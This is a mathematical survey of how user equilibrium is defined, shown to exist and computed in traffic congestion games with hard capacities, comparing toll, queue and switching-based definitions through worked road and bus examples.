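# Existence and computation of user equilibria in congestion games with hard capacities

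## Routing games and what a hard capacity changes

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share resources that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. The standard example is road traffic, where each driver's best route depends on the routes other drivers choose. A user equilibrium is a pattern of traffic in which nobody could arrive sooner by taking another route. Transport planners compute such equilibria to forecast how a new lane, a lower bridge toll or a tram line would affect traffic. The same mathematics describes passengers choosing between trains or car owners choosing between charging stations.

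In the classical model, a road can carry any amount of traffic, but travel slows as traffic increases. Many real resources have a hard capacity, a limit that no flow may exceed. For example, a bus has a fixed number of places, and a landing pad takes one aircraft at a time. In a model with a hard capacity, there may be no user equilibrium under the usual definition. Researchers have modified the definition in several ways, which differ in which traffic patterns count as equilibria. This affects when an equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find.

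### The game without capacities

*Bounding the inefficiency of equilibria in nonatomic congestion games* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2004) studies a nonatomic version of the congestion games that Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. The players form a continuum, and each is too small to change the total load alone. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) defends this simplification mainly on computational grounds, since traffic problems with indivisible vehicles are extremely hard to solve even on small networks. A fraction of a car also makes little difference on a road that carries a thousand cars an hour. The simplification matters much more with hard capacities.

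The game has a finite set $E$ of resources, which in a road network are the edges. Travellers belong to commodities. A commodity $i$ is a group with a common origin and destination, a total demand $d_i$, and a set $P_i$ of permitted routes, where each route is a set of edges. A route flow $x$ is a list that gives, for each commodity $i$ and each route $p$ in $P_i$, the amount $x_{i,p}$ of the commodity on that route. The amounts cannot be negative and must serve the whole demand:

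$$x_{i,p} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{p \in P_i} x_{i,p} = d_i .$$

Let $X$ be the set of all such route flows. The load $x_e$ of an edge is the total flow on all routes that contain it. Each edge $e$ has a cost $\ell_e(x_e)$, usually a travel time, which is continuous and never falls as the load rises. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges, $\ell_p(x) = \sum_{e \in p} \ell_e(x_e)$. These costs are separable, meaning that the cost of each edge depends only on its own load.

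The idea of equilibrium in such a system is much older than game theory. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace it to Kohl in 1841 and Knight in 1924, but the formulation that stuck is John Glen Wardrop's, from 1952. His first principle begins: "The journey times on all the routes actually used are equal". It adds that they are less than the time a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. In modern notation, which allows ties, a route flow $x$ is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for every commodity $i$ and all routes $p, q \in P_i$,

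$$x_{i,p} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_p(x) \le \ell_q(x).$$

Every used route has minimum cost among the routes of its commodity. Both sides of the inequality use the costs at the current flow $x$, so the definition ignores how the switch itself would change the load. One could instead move a small positive amount of flow from $p$ to $q$ and compare the old cost of $p$ with the new cost of $q$. Graf and Harks (2022), in *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria*, recall a 1969 result of Dafermos and Sparrow that the two definitions are equivalent when costs are continuous and separable. Extra flow can only raise the cost of $q$, so a Wardrop equilibrium also satisfies the second definition, and as the amount of flow moved shrinks to zero, the second condition becomes the first.

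Martin Beckmann and his co-authors found in 1956 that one can obtain these equilibria by minimising a single function:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \sum_{e \in E} \int_0^{x_e} \ell_e(z)\, dz .$$

This holds because the derivative of this sum with respect to the flow on route $p$ is $\ell_p(x)$. Moving a little flow from $p$ to $q$ therefore changes the sum at the rate $\ell_q(x) - \ell_p(x)$. At a minimum no such move can lower the sum, which is Wardrop's condition. Since travel times never fall with load, the sum is convex, so a flow that no small move can improve is a minimum over all of $X$. The sum differs from the total travel time, $\sum_e x_e \ell_e(x_e)$, and has no obvious physical meaning. Boyles and colleagues suggest reading it as a potential energy, in which each route pushes travellers away with a force equal to its travel time.

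An equivalent condition does without the integral. A route flow $x^*$ is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{p \in P_i} \ell_p(x^*)\,\bigl(y_{i,p} - x^*_{i,p}\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in X .$$

This is a variational inequality. Its solution is a point in a fixed set from which no move within the set lowers total cost, when costs are held at their values at that point. An equilibrium $x^*$ satisfies it because, with costs fixed at their values under $x^*$, travellers who are all on lowest-cost routes cannot reduce their total cost by switching routes. Conversely, if some travellers were on a higher-cost route, moving them to a lowest-cost one would reduce the total and violate the inequality. The argument does not use separability, so the variational inequality still characterises equilibrium when traffic on one road slows traffic on another.

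Correa and colleagues note that in the classical model an equilibrium always exists, all equilibria have the same total travel time, and standard methods compute an equilibrium efficiently.

A network with two roads is enough to see all of this, and also what goes wrong later. Two units of travellers want to get from one town to another. The fast road takes $1 + x$ hours when its load is $x$, and the slow road always takes 4 hours. Even with everybody on it, the fast road takes only 3 hours, so everybody uses it and nobody wants to leave. Beckmann's function for a fast-road load of $x$ is

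$$\int_0^x (1+z)\,dz + 4(2-x) = 8 - 3x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 ,$$

with derivative $x - 3$, the difference between the times on the two roads. The derivative is negative all the way from 0 to 2, so the minimum is at $x = 2$. The variational inequality agrees. At frozen times of 3 and 4 hours, the equilibrium costs 6 hours in total, and sending any amount of traffic to the slow road costs more.

### A limit, as opposed to a steep cost

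Now suppose the fast road can hold at most one unit. In general, each edge $e$ has a capacity $c_e$, possibly infinite, and a feasible flow is a route flow in $X$ with $x_e \le c_e$ on every edge. An edge is saturated when its load equals its capacity.

Traffic engineers already use the word "capacity" in a looser sense. The most common cost function in practice, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, gives the time on a road as $t_0\,(1 + 0.15\,(x/u)^4)$ with its usual parameters, where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road, $x$ is the flow and $u$ is the "practical capacity". The flow can exceed $u$. Compared with an empty road, the trip takes 15 per cent longer at $x = u$ and 3.4 times as long at $x = 2u$. Boyles and colleagues interpret a flow above $u$ as demand that exceeds what the road can serve, with the excess waiting in a queue. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous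 Valuations*, call such effects soft congestion, and reserve hard congestion for limits that flow cannot violate, such as landing slots, charging ports and parking spaces. Graf and Harks add tunnels where operators cap the number of vehicles to leave room for an emergency, and districts where a local authority caps traffic to limit exhaust fumes.

With the limit in place, the fast road in the example carries at most one unit of travellers and takes at most 2 hours, so at least one unit must use the slow road, which takes 4 hours. The natural outcome is a full fast road, with one unit taking 2 hours and one unit taking 4. Neither this nor any other feasible flow is a Wardrop equilibrium, because every feasible flow leaves some travellers on a road at least two hours slower than the alternative. With buses, there may be only one feasible flow. If two units of passengers have two buses to choose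 from, one faster than the other, and each bus holds one unit, then the only way to seat everybody is to fill both buses. This is not a Wardrop equilibrium, because half the passengers are on the slower bus.

Replacing the hard limit with a cost that rises steeply near it makes Wardrop's definition work again, but it changes the travel times. Suppose the fast road's cost gains a barrier term of $\theta/(1-x)$ hours, where $\theta$ is a small positive number. The cost is then continuous below a load of 1 and goes to infinity as the load approaches 1, so the load never reaches the limit. Travellers join the fast road until it too takes 4 hours, which happens at a load of $2 - \sqrt{1+\theta}$. This load is about 0.995 for $\theta = 0.01$ and tends to 1 as $\theta$ shrinks, so the loads approach the natural split. However small $\theta$ is, though, the fast road takes 4 hours at equilibrium,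 so the two units together spend 8 hours travelling, against 6 under the hard limit. Correa and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the total time stays at 4 as the barrier term shrinks, against 3 in the capacitated network.

A steep cost function therefore models a resource that everyone may enter but that becomes very unpleasant to use when nearly full. That may well be right for a queue at a bridge, but it seems wrong for a bus, where taking the last seat does not double the travel time. On the practical side, Correa and colleagues cite work from 1981 by Boyce and others, who found that such cost functions give unrealistically long travel times and send traffic on roundabout routes, and work by Larsson and Patriksson, who objected that they make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

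Boyles and colleagues argue instead that a proper treatment of capacity needs a dynamic model, in which queues form and dissolve over time. This is a serious point for ordinary roads, since cars that do not fit must wait somewhere, and a static model cannot represent them waiting. But adding time does not settle how to define an equilibrium under hard capacities. In a dynamic model with queues, a driver may still choose any route and only suffers the delay. Graf and Harks contrast this with a hard limit, which removes some choices altogether, so they must again decide, now in a dynamic setting, which switches a traveller may make.

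### Why single travellers do not rescue the definition

Another approach is to leave the set of choices unchanged and put the limit into the costs, so that everyone on the fast road incurs an infinite cost whenever its load exceeds 1. One can then look for a Nash equilibrium in the literal sense, a flow in which no single traveller gains by switching alone. There are three cases, depending on the load $x$ of the fast road.

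- If $x < 1$, there is room. Anyone on the slow road saves $3 - x$ hours by switching, which is more than two hours.
- If $x > 1$, everyone on the fast road pays an infinite cost and would rather spend 4 hours on the slow one.
- If $x = 1$, a traveller on the slow road has measure zero, meaning that she adds nothing to the load. She switches, the load is still exactly 1, the limit still holds, and her trip falls from 4 hours to 2.

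So no flow is stable. The last case is surprising because it rules out the split that looked natural. Su and colleagues, who define equilibrium in terms of single deviations, reach the same result.

The problem arises because the traffic is modeled as a continuum. If 200 cars of size 0.01 replace the two units of fluid, the fast road has room for exactly 100 of them. Once it is full, another car would bring the load to 1.01 and incur the infinite cost, so the other 100 stay where they are and the split is an equilibrium. A car of size zero adds nothing to the load, so it can never push the road over its limit.

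Dafermos and Sparrow showed that, with continuous costs, testing a flow by letting a single traveller move is equivalent to testing it by letting a small group move. A hard capacity also breaks this equivalence, because a saturated edge always has room for a single traveller but never for a group of positive size. Wardrop's wording refers to a "single vehicle", so it implies the test that ignores the capacity.

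### Which faster routes are open

Most of the proposed repairs accept the split of one unit on each road, but they differ over why travellers stay on the slow road when the other is two hours faster. The general question is which faster routes count as open to a traveller, or, as the later literature calls them, available alternatives. The answer hardly affects the outcome in a network with only two roads, but in larger networks, where routes share some edges and not others, it can determine whether a flow is an equilibrium.

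One approach leaves the fast road open to everybody but adds a charge. A toll worth two hours, or a two-hour queue at the entrance, raises the road's cost to 4, and Wardrop's condition holds again with the charge included. The multipliers on the capacity constraints in Beckmann's program can serve as such charges. Correa and colleagues, among others, add no charge and instead treat a route as closed to a group of travellers if even a small positive amount of them could not switch to it without pushing some load past its limit. Transit researchers often focus instead on the loading rule, which determines who gets a place when there are too few. In *Schedule-based transit assignment model with travel strategies and capacity constraints*, passengers already on board keep their places, those on the platform board in order of arrival or at random, and anyone left behind waits for the next vehicle.

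## Capacities as prices or queues

The oldest fix leaves every route open to everyone and uses charges or waits to keep loads within capacity. It adds the capacities to Beckmann's program as constraints and defines an equilibrium as a solution of the resulting program. Larsson and Patriksson (1999), in *Side constrained traffic equilibrium models*, cite capacitated models from as early as 1961. They also repeat Hearn's 1980 complaint that models without capacities put far more traffic on some roads than engineers knew to be realistic. Planners therefore ignored the results or adjusted trip tables and delay formulas until the output looked right. Adding a limit for the road in question is simpler and easier to defend.

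### The program and its multipliers

Let $Z$ be the set of feasible flows. The program is

$$\min_{x \in Z} \; \sum_{e \in E} \int_0^{x_e} \ell_e(z)\, dz .$$

The minimization problem has a solution whenever a feasible flow exists, because a continuous function attains its minimum on a nonempty, closed and bounded set. If costs rise strictly with load, every solution has the same edge loads, although several route flows may produce them.

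Why would self-interested travellers end up at this minimum? Give each edge a nonnegative number $\lambda_e$, called its multiplier, and replace the capacity constraints with a penalty $\sum_e \lambda_e (x_e - c_e)$ in the objective. The terms $\lambda_e c_e$ are constants, so the new objective is, up to a constant, Beckmann's function for a network without capacities in which edge $e$ costs $\ell_e(x_e) + \lambda_e$. Its minimisers are the Wardrop equilibria of that network. A standard result of convex optimisation then links the two problems. A feasible flow $x$ solves the capacitated program if and only if there are multipliers $\lambda_e \ge 0$ with

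$$\lambda_e\,(c_e - x_e) = 0 \quad \text{for every edge } e,$$

$$x_{i,p} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_p(x) + \sum_{e \in p} \lambda_e \;\le\; \ell_q(x) + \sum_{e \in q} \lambda_e \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } p, q \in P_i .$$

The first condition allows a positive multiplier only on a saturated edge. The second is Wardrop's condition with the multipliers added to the travel costs. Together they are sufficient for optimality. If $x$ satisfies them, it minimises the penalised objective, so no feasible flow $y$ has a lower penalised value. The penalty is zero at $x$ and zero or negative at $y$, so $y$ cannot have a lower value without the penalty either.

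In the two-road example, the program minimises $8 - 3x + \tfrac12 x^2$ over loads $x$ from 0 to 1. The derivative $x - 3$ is still $-2$ at $x = 1$, so the minimum is at the capacity limit and the multiplier is 2 hours, the difference in travel time between the two roads. Jorgensen, whom Larsson and Patriksson quote, described the multiplier in 1963 as the time that users of full routes save compared with the fastest route still available.

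The multiplier does not measure what extra capacity is worth to travellers as a group. Without a queue, total travel time with a capacity of $c$ is $c(1+c) + 4(2-c)$ hours. At $c = 1$, this falls by only 1 hour per unit of extra capacity, because each traveller who switches to the fast road saves 2 hours but slows down everyone already on it.

### A toll or a queue

The multiplier $\lambda_e$ is commonly read as either a toll or a waiting time. In the first reading, an authority charges each user of the edge an amount worth $\lambda_e$. In the second, each user waits for time $\lambda_e$ in a queue at the saturated edge. According to Larsson and Patriksson, Payne and Thompson worked out the queue reading in 1975 for roads with constant travel times, and Miller and others extended it in the same year to travel times that depend on load. In a "queue equilibrium", edges with spare capacity have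 no queue, which is the first of the two conditions above. Larsson and Patriksson reviewed these results in 1995 and generalised them in 1999. They picture a road with traffic lights at its exit, where cars first move in a stream and then stand in a queue. The queue is short compared with the road, so it does not slow the stream. A driver who minimises driving time plus waiting time then behaves as Wardrop assumed, and nobody has to set a price. In *Stochastic user equilibrium assignment in networks with queues* (1995), full links likewise generate just enough delay to match demand to capacity.

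A toll and a queue produce the same loads but different travel times. In the two-road example, travellers spend a total of 6 hours on the road under the toll and 8 hours under the queue. The two can also be combined, so a toll worth half an hour would leave a queue of an hour and a half. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, suggest that an authority could find the right toll by raising it wherever there is a queue until the queue disappears. They caution that this requires a way to convert money into time and an authority able to hold traffic exactly at capacity without a queue forming. The conversion is more complicated when travellers value time differently, but tolls are still possible. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) cites complete characterisations of the flows that edge prices can produce with such travellers.

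What a planner should do can depend on whether there is a toll or a queue. Gasnikov and colleagues retell an example from Nesterov and de Palma, whose "stable dynamics" model gives each road a constant travel time and a capacity. Each hour, 1,500 vehicles travel from town 1 to town 3, and another 1,500 from town 2 to town 3. The direct road from 1 to 3 takes 60 minutes, the road from 1 to 2 takes 15, and the road from 2 to 3 takes 30. Each road can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour.

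Going through town 2 would take drivers from town 1 only 45 minutes, but the road from 2 to 3 has room for just 500 of them. The other 1,000 take the direct road, which takes an hour. The multiplier on the full road must equal the 15-minute difference between the two routes. If it is a wait, the local drivers from town 2 wait as well, and their trip takes 45 minutes instead of 30. Closing the road from 1 to 2 would save them 15 minutes without slowing the drivers from town 1, who need an hour either way. This is a case of Braess's paradox, in which removing a road helps some drivers and hurts none.

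If the multiplier is a toll instead, each hour's traffic spends 2,125 vehicle-hours on the road, compared with 2,625 with the queue and 2,250 with the link closed. An authority that wants to minimise total travel time should therefore keep the link if it can charge a toll and close it otherwise.

The queue reading also helps explain the steep cost functions that pushed the fast road to 4 hours. For roads with a constant travel time $t$, Gasnikov and colleagues use the cost $t\,(1 - \mu \ln(1 - x/c))$, which goes to infinity as the load $x$ approaches the capacity $c$. As $\mu$ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes flat at $t$ up to the capacity and then vertical, so a full road can have any travel time of at least $t$. In the limit, the extra time above $t$ is the multiplier. A steep cost function therefore exaggerates travel times on a full road only if drivers do not queue there.

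### Shared limits and interacting costs

Some limits apply to several roads at once. A city may cap the traffic entering its centre by any street, or two streams may compete for the same green phase of a traffic light. Larsson and Patriksson cover such cases with constraints $g_k(x) \le 0$, where each $g_k$ is a convex and continuously differentiable function of the edge loads. They assume separable, strictly increasing costs and, if some $g_k$ is not linear, a regularity condition known as a constraint qualification. A flow that meets the constraints then minimises Beckmann's function under them if and only if there are multipliers $\mu_k \ge 0$, with $\mu_k = 0$ for every constraint that has slack, such that the flow is a Wardrop equilibrium for the edge costs

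$$\ell_e(x_e) + \sum_k \mu_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_e}(x) .$$

For an ordinary capacity, $g_k(x) = x_e - c_e$, the derivative is 1 and the extra term is $\lambda_e$. If the constraint is $2x_1 + x_2 \le c$, a vehicle on road 1 uses twice as much of the shared capacity as one on road 2, so it pays twice as much or waits twice as long.

Costs may also interact, for example when trucks delay cars more than cars delay trucks. Beckmann's function relies on integrating the cost of each edge separately, so it no longer applies directly. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* recalls a result by Dafermos that a convex program still exists if the matrix of cost derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Symmetry means that an extra vehicle on road $a$ slows road $b$ exactly as much as an extra vehicle on $b$ slows $a$. Without it there is in general no function to minimise, and the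 variational inequality serves as the definition instead. A variational equilibrium is a feasible flow $x^*$ such that

$$\sum_i \sum_{p \in P_i} \ell_p(x^*)\,\bigl(y_{i,p} - x^*_{i,p}\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in Z .$$

This inequality differs from the classical one only in that $y$ must also satisfy the capacity constraints. With separable costs, its solutions are exactly those of the capacitated program.

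The multipliers still exist after this change. If the costs are fixed at their values under $x^*$, the inequality means that $x^*$ minimises a linear function over $Z$. The dual variables for the capacities in this linear program satisfy the two conditions from before. Every variational equilibrium is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium of a network with suitable charges, whether or not the costs have an integral.

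### Variational Wardrop equilibria

The same definition applies to choices other than routes. For example, an electricity customer can spread a car's charging over many hours, and the grid limits total consumption in each hour. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, study a continuum of players $\theta$ in $[0,1]$. Each player chooses an action $x_\theta$ from a convex and compact set. Her cost is convex in her own action and otherwise depends only on the aggregate $\int x_\theta\, d\theta$. A coupling constraint, which applies to the players jointly, requires this aggregate to stay in a convex and compact set $A$.

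Since a single player cannot affect the aggregate, Jacquot and Wan define equilibrium through changes by the population as a whole. If $g_\theta(x)$ is the marginal cost to player $\theta$ of her own action, a profile $x^*$ that meets the constraint is a variational Wardrop equilibrium when

$$\int_0^1 \bigl\langle g_\theta(x^*),\, y_\theta - x^*_\theta \bigr\rangle\, d\theta \ge 0$$

for every profile $y$ that also meets it. Where costs have kinks, a subgradient takes the place of the marginal cost.

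Their existence theorem requires, besides boundedness, measurability and continuity, that the game be monotone:

$$\int_0^1 \bigl\langle g_\theta(x) - g_\theta(y),\, x_\theta - y_\theta \bigr\rangle\, d\theta \ge 0 \quad \text{for all profiles } x, y .$$

Roughly, when the population moves towards some action, the marginal cost of that action must not fall. Without the coupling constraint, continuity would be enough and the costs would not have to be convex. If equality holds only when $x = y$, there is at most one equilibrium. If it holds only when the two aggregates are equal, all equilibria have the same aggregate.

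Monotonicity is a mild condition in congestion games. In *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players*, Wan, Jacquot and colleagues (2018) consider finitely many populations of identical players, with continuous, convex and non-decreasing resource costs, concave private utilities, and convex action sets and coupling constraint. These assumptions guarantee monotonicity, and an equilibrium exists in which all members of each population act alike. They use these equilibria to approximate games with many individual players. In their test on electric-vehicle charging, computing the approximation was six times faster than solving the original game, with a relative error below 2 per cent.

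### Objections and replies

Graf and Harks object that most of the transport literature defines equilibrium by the program or the variational inequality itself, without specifying a game or which switches travellers may consider. Larsson and Patriksson call such models "behavioural" only in the sense that travellers experience the constraints as costs, such as delays.

One reply is that the charges define the missing game. Once travellers pay them, the network needs no capacities and anyone may switch to any route. In the two-road example, a driver who leaves the slow road now exchanges 4 hours for 2 hours of driving and a charge worth 2 hours, so she gains nothing. A flow can therefore pass the single-traveller test, which none could when the limit was an infinite cost. Su and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed charges, the Nash equilibria of the game without capacities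 are the solutions of a Beckmann-type program, even if travellers also choose among destinations that they value differently.

Another reply starts from games with finitely many players, where one player's switch does use up capacity. Such a game has generalised Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by a switch that respects the shared limit. Some of these are variational, meaning that they also solve the inequality over all jointly feasible profiles. Jacquot and Wan concede that a variational Wardrop equilibrium is not stable against single deviations, but they prove that in strongly monotone games it is the limit of variational Nash equilibria, which are stable, as the players become small. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) bounds the distance between variational Nash and variational Wardrop equilibria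 by a quantity that falls as the population grows. These results show that the definition makes sense in the limit, but they do not explain why players would reach a variational equilibrium. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) notes that the choice arises only with coupling constraints, since without them every equilibrium is variational.

The choice matters most when nobody collects a charge and no queue forms. Suppose that towns A and B each send one unit of drivers to a city, and that both can use a bridge with room for one unit. The trip over the bridge takes 2 hours from either town. The alternative road takes 4 hours from A and 3 from B. The program assigns the whole bridge to drivers from A, who save more time by using it. But if drivers from B already fill the bridge, no group from A can get on, and without a charge drivers from B have no reason to leave. No multiplier supports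 this flow, because drivers from B would leave the bridge if the charge exceeded 1 hour, while it takes a charge of at least 2 hours to keep drivers from A away. Drivers from A would get the bridge under a toll or an open queue, but not under a rule that lets current users keep their places.

Larsson and Patriksson accept that their interpretation depends on travellers feeling the constraint as a cost. That seems plausible at a traffic light but less so on a full bus with a fixed fare. A market can sometimes set the price. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* discusses schemes in which travellers trade a limited number of credits, so the authority sets only the quantity. The formulation is still used for such policy limits. For instance, *Urban Congestion Patterns under High Electric Vehicle Penetration* (2026) attaches multipliers to both road capacities and environmental rules.

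Even where a charge exists, the model may not determine its size. When A's drivers fill the bridge, any multiplier between 1 and 2 hours satisfies the conditions. If A had one and a half units of drivers, they would use both of their routes, and the equal costs would fix the multiplier at 2. When two buses of different speeds are both full, only the difference between their multipliers is fixed, so both can rise together without limit. Larsson and Patriksson point out that this is convenient for an authority, which can choose among several tolls that work equally well. Dial, for example, devised algorithms that find the tolls with the lowest total revenue. But it is a weakness for forecasting delays. Larsson and Patriksson say that the queues that actually arise in such cases depend on how traffic reached its equilibrium, which a static model does not record.

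A steady-state model also does not explain how the queue formed. In a steady state, vehicles join the queue as fast as they leave it, so its length must date from an earlier period when more vehicles arrived than the road could take. Larsson and Patriksson add simple dynamics in which the wait grows without bound while traffic exceeds a limit, shrinks to zero while traffic is below it, and stays constant when traffic equals it. Under these assumptions, and if the constraint functions never fall as loads rise, they prove that every stationary flow solves the program, but not that traffic converges to a stationary flow. Gasnikov and colleagues add that the multiplier is only a time, and that calculating the queue's length requires a separate dynamic model.

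Other researchers build the queue into the static model. Bliemer, Raadsen and colleagues (2014), in *Capacity constrained stochastic static traffic assignment with residual point queues*, criticize ordinary static models for predicting flows above capacity and putting congestion in the wrong places. Their model represents queues explicitly and describes how traffic passes through junctions. *Modeling the residual queue and queue-dependent capacity in a static traffic assignment* (2025) also lets a road's capacity depend on its queue. In its example, two roads could carry 1,200 vehicles an hour without a queue if each took 600, but that split is not an equilibrium because the roads have different speeds when empty. At equilibrium, a queue makes up the difference in travel time.

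In a fully dynamic model, the set of feasible flows may no longer be convex, which makes the problem harder. Graf and Harks give an example in which traffic can take either of two roads to a third road with limited room. If everyone takes the same road, congestion spreads out their arrivals and the third road never overfills. If they split evenly, both halves are delayed less, arrive at a higher combined rate and exceed the limit. In an extended version of this network, the variational inequality has no solution, which refutes an existence claim that Zhong and others published in 2011. Graf and Harks conclude that a general definition has to start from the switches available to travellers.

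## Capacities as limits on switching

An equilibrium can also be defined without charges or queues, by which routes travellers are able to switch to. Travellers may then stay on a slow route because they cannot get onto a faster one, like the drivers from A when drivers from B fill the bridge. Researchers have defined the possible switches in at least four ways, which agree on two separate roads but not always when routes share edges or when traffic on one road slows another.

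### Spare capacity on every edge

The simplest rule is that a route is an available alternative only if every edge on it has room. Correa and colleagues trace it to Jorgensen in 1963 and to Larsson and Patriksson. A route $q$ is unsaturated at a feasible flow $x$ if $x_e < c_e$ on all its edges. The flow is an equilibrium under this rule if, for every commodity $i$ and all $p, q \in P_i$,

$$x_{i,p} > 0 \text{ and } q \text{ unsaturated} \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_p(x) \le \ell_q(x).$$

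A passenger cannot switch to a faster bus if it is full. At an equilibrium under this limit, every route faster than the slowest one in use therefore has at least one full edge.

A problem arises when routes share a full edge, as Marcotte, Nguyen and Schoeb observed in 2004. Suppose a full bridge leads to a fork, where one road takes 1 hour and the other takes 2, and neither road has a capacity limit. Every route crosses the bridge, so every route is saturated, and any division of the traffic at the fork counts as an equilibrium, even one with everybody on the 2-hour road. Yet a driver who switched to the 1-hour road would need no extra room on the bridge, because that driver is already crossing it.

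Graf and Harks make the mistake visible by restating the rule in an equivalent form, which adds a small amount of flow to the new route without removing it from the old one. This counts the switching drivers twice on every edge that the two routes share.

### Any switch that fits

The obvious correction is to take the flow off the old route. For two routes $p, q \in P_i$, let $x(\varepsilon, p, q)$ be the flow that results from $x$ when $\varepsilon$ units of commodity $i$ move from $p$ to $q$. Graf and Harks attribute the resulting definition to Smith (1984), in *Two alternative definitions of traffic equilibrium*. A feasible flow $x$ is user-optimised if, for every commodity $i$ and all $p, q \in P_i$ with $x_{i,p} > 0$,

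$$\ell_p(x) \le \ell_q\bigl(x(\varepsilon, p, q)\bigr) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon \in (0, x_{i,p}] \text{ with } x(\varepsilon, p, q) \in Z .$$

This handles the fork, since moving drivers from the 2-hour road to the 1-hour road leaves the load on the bridge unchanged. However, the definition also lets any amount of a route's flow, up to all of it, move at once, which can matter even without capacities.

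For example, suppose one unit of traffic can use a main road or a side road whose drivers must give way to the main road. With loads $x_m$ and $x_s$, the main road takes $1.5 + x_m$ hours and the side road takes $1 + x_s + 2x_m$. If everybody uses the main road, it takes 2.5 hours, and a single driver who switched to the side road would take 3 hours, so this is a Wardrop equilibrium. If $\varepsilon$ units move to the side road together, they add $\varepsilon$ hours to its travel time, but the reduced traffic on the main road subtracts $2\varepsilon$, so the side road takes $3 - \varepsilon$ hours. A group of more than half the drivers can therefore save time by moving together, so the flow is not user-optimised.

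Graf and Harks regard such coordination as unrealistic. It also affects whether an equilibrium exists. Smith showed that with interactions at junctions or between modes of transport, there may be no user-optimised flow even though a Wardrop equilibrium exists.

Heydecker (1986), in *On the definition of traffic equilibrium*, compared both definitions with a new one. As Graf and Harks describe it, the new definition compares the two routes after the switch, so the condition is $\ell_p(x(\varepsilon,p,q)) \le \ell_q(x(\varepsilon,p,q))$. In the example, the main road then takes $2.5 - \varepsilon$ hours and the side road $3 - \varepsilon$. The drivers who switched would have done even better by staying while others switched, so the flow with everybody on the main road is an equilibrium again. Heydecker found conditions on the costs under which Wardrop's definition is equivalent to each of the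 other two, and discussed an example in which the equivalence fails.

### Groups that shrink to nothing

Another way to exclude coordination is to consider only very small groups. Bernstein and Smith (1994) take this approach in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*, which deals with costs that jump, for instance because a toll rises in steps. This is Tony E. Smith, not the M. J. Smith of 1984.

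Suppose one road takes 1 hour, but everyone on it pays a toll worth 2 hours once its load exceeds 1. A second road takes 2 hours, and there are two units of traffic. With one unit on each road, Wardrop's condition fails because the first road is an hour faster. Yet if any group switched to it, however small, they would trigger the toll, and their travel time and toll together would be worth 3 hours, so it seems right to call this flow an equilibrium.

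A hard capacity is the extreme case, in which the toll is infinite. Define the cost of an edge as

$$\tilde\ell_e(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_e(x_e) & \text{if } x_e \le c_e, \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and let $\tilde\ell_p$ be the sum of these costs along route $p$. A feasible flow $x$ is a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium if, for every commodity $i$ and all $p, q \in P_i$ with $x_{i,p} > 0$,

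$$\tilde\ell_p(x) \le \liminf_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \tilde\ell_q\bigl(x(\varepsilon, p, q)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest cost that a group switching to $q$ can approach as its size shrinks to zero. For the full fast road of the earlier example, this cost is infinite. On the main road and the side road it is 3 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for staying, so nobody leaves the main road.

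The cost $\tilde\ell_e$ is finite at a load of exactly $c_e$ and jumps only beyond it, so a full road remains usable for those already on it. Costs that take the lower value at an upward jump are lower semicontinuous, which is the property in the paper's title. Bernstein and Smith proved that for such costs their definition reduces to Wardrop's when there are no jumps, and that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions.

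### The capacitated user equilibrium

The same idea works without infinite costs. Correa and colleagues phrase it as a condition on small groups of drivers who share a route: none of them can lower its cost by switching to another. Their proofs make the role of the capacities explicit. A feasible flow $x$ is a capacitated user equilibrium if there are no commodity $i$, routes $p, q \in P_i$ with $x_{i,p} > 0$ and number $\bar\varepsilon > 0$ such that

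$$x(\varepsilon, p, q) \in Z \;\text{ and }\; \ell_q\bigl(x(\varepsilon, p, q)\bigr) < \ell_p(x) \quad \text{for all } 0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon .$$

The name has several meanings in the literature. Correa and colleagues use it for the spare-capacity definition, which they preferred for their theorems because it is broader. They offer the condition on small groups as an alternative. Larsson and Patriksson used the name in 1995 for solutions of Beckmann's program with capacities. Su and colleagues use it for the condition on small groups, following Tim Roughgarden's 2005 book *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, and this report does the same from here on.

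When costs are continuous, nondecreasing and separable, a flow is a capacitated user equilibrium exactly when it is a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium. Both definitions then come down to the same test, which needs only the current flow. For every used route $p$ and every other route $q$ of the same commodity,

$$\ell_p(x) \le \ell_q(x) \quad \text{or} \quad x_e = c_e \text{ for some edge } e \in q \setminus p .$$

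To see this, note that a switch from $p$ to $q$ adds load only to the edges of $q$ that are not on $p$.

- Suppose one of those edges is full. Then no positive amount of flow can switch, so the capacitated definition excludes the switch. The limit in the Bernstein-Smith definition is infinite, so that condition holds too.
- Suppose none of them is full. Small switches then fit, and by continuity the cost of $q$ after the switch tends to $\ell_q(x)$ as the group shrinks. The Bernstein-Smith condition becomes $\ell_p(x) \le \ell_q(x)$. If this inequality fails, every sufficiently small group gains by switching, so the flow is not a capacitated user equilibrium either. If it holds, no group gains, because its own arrival can only raise the cost of $q$.

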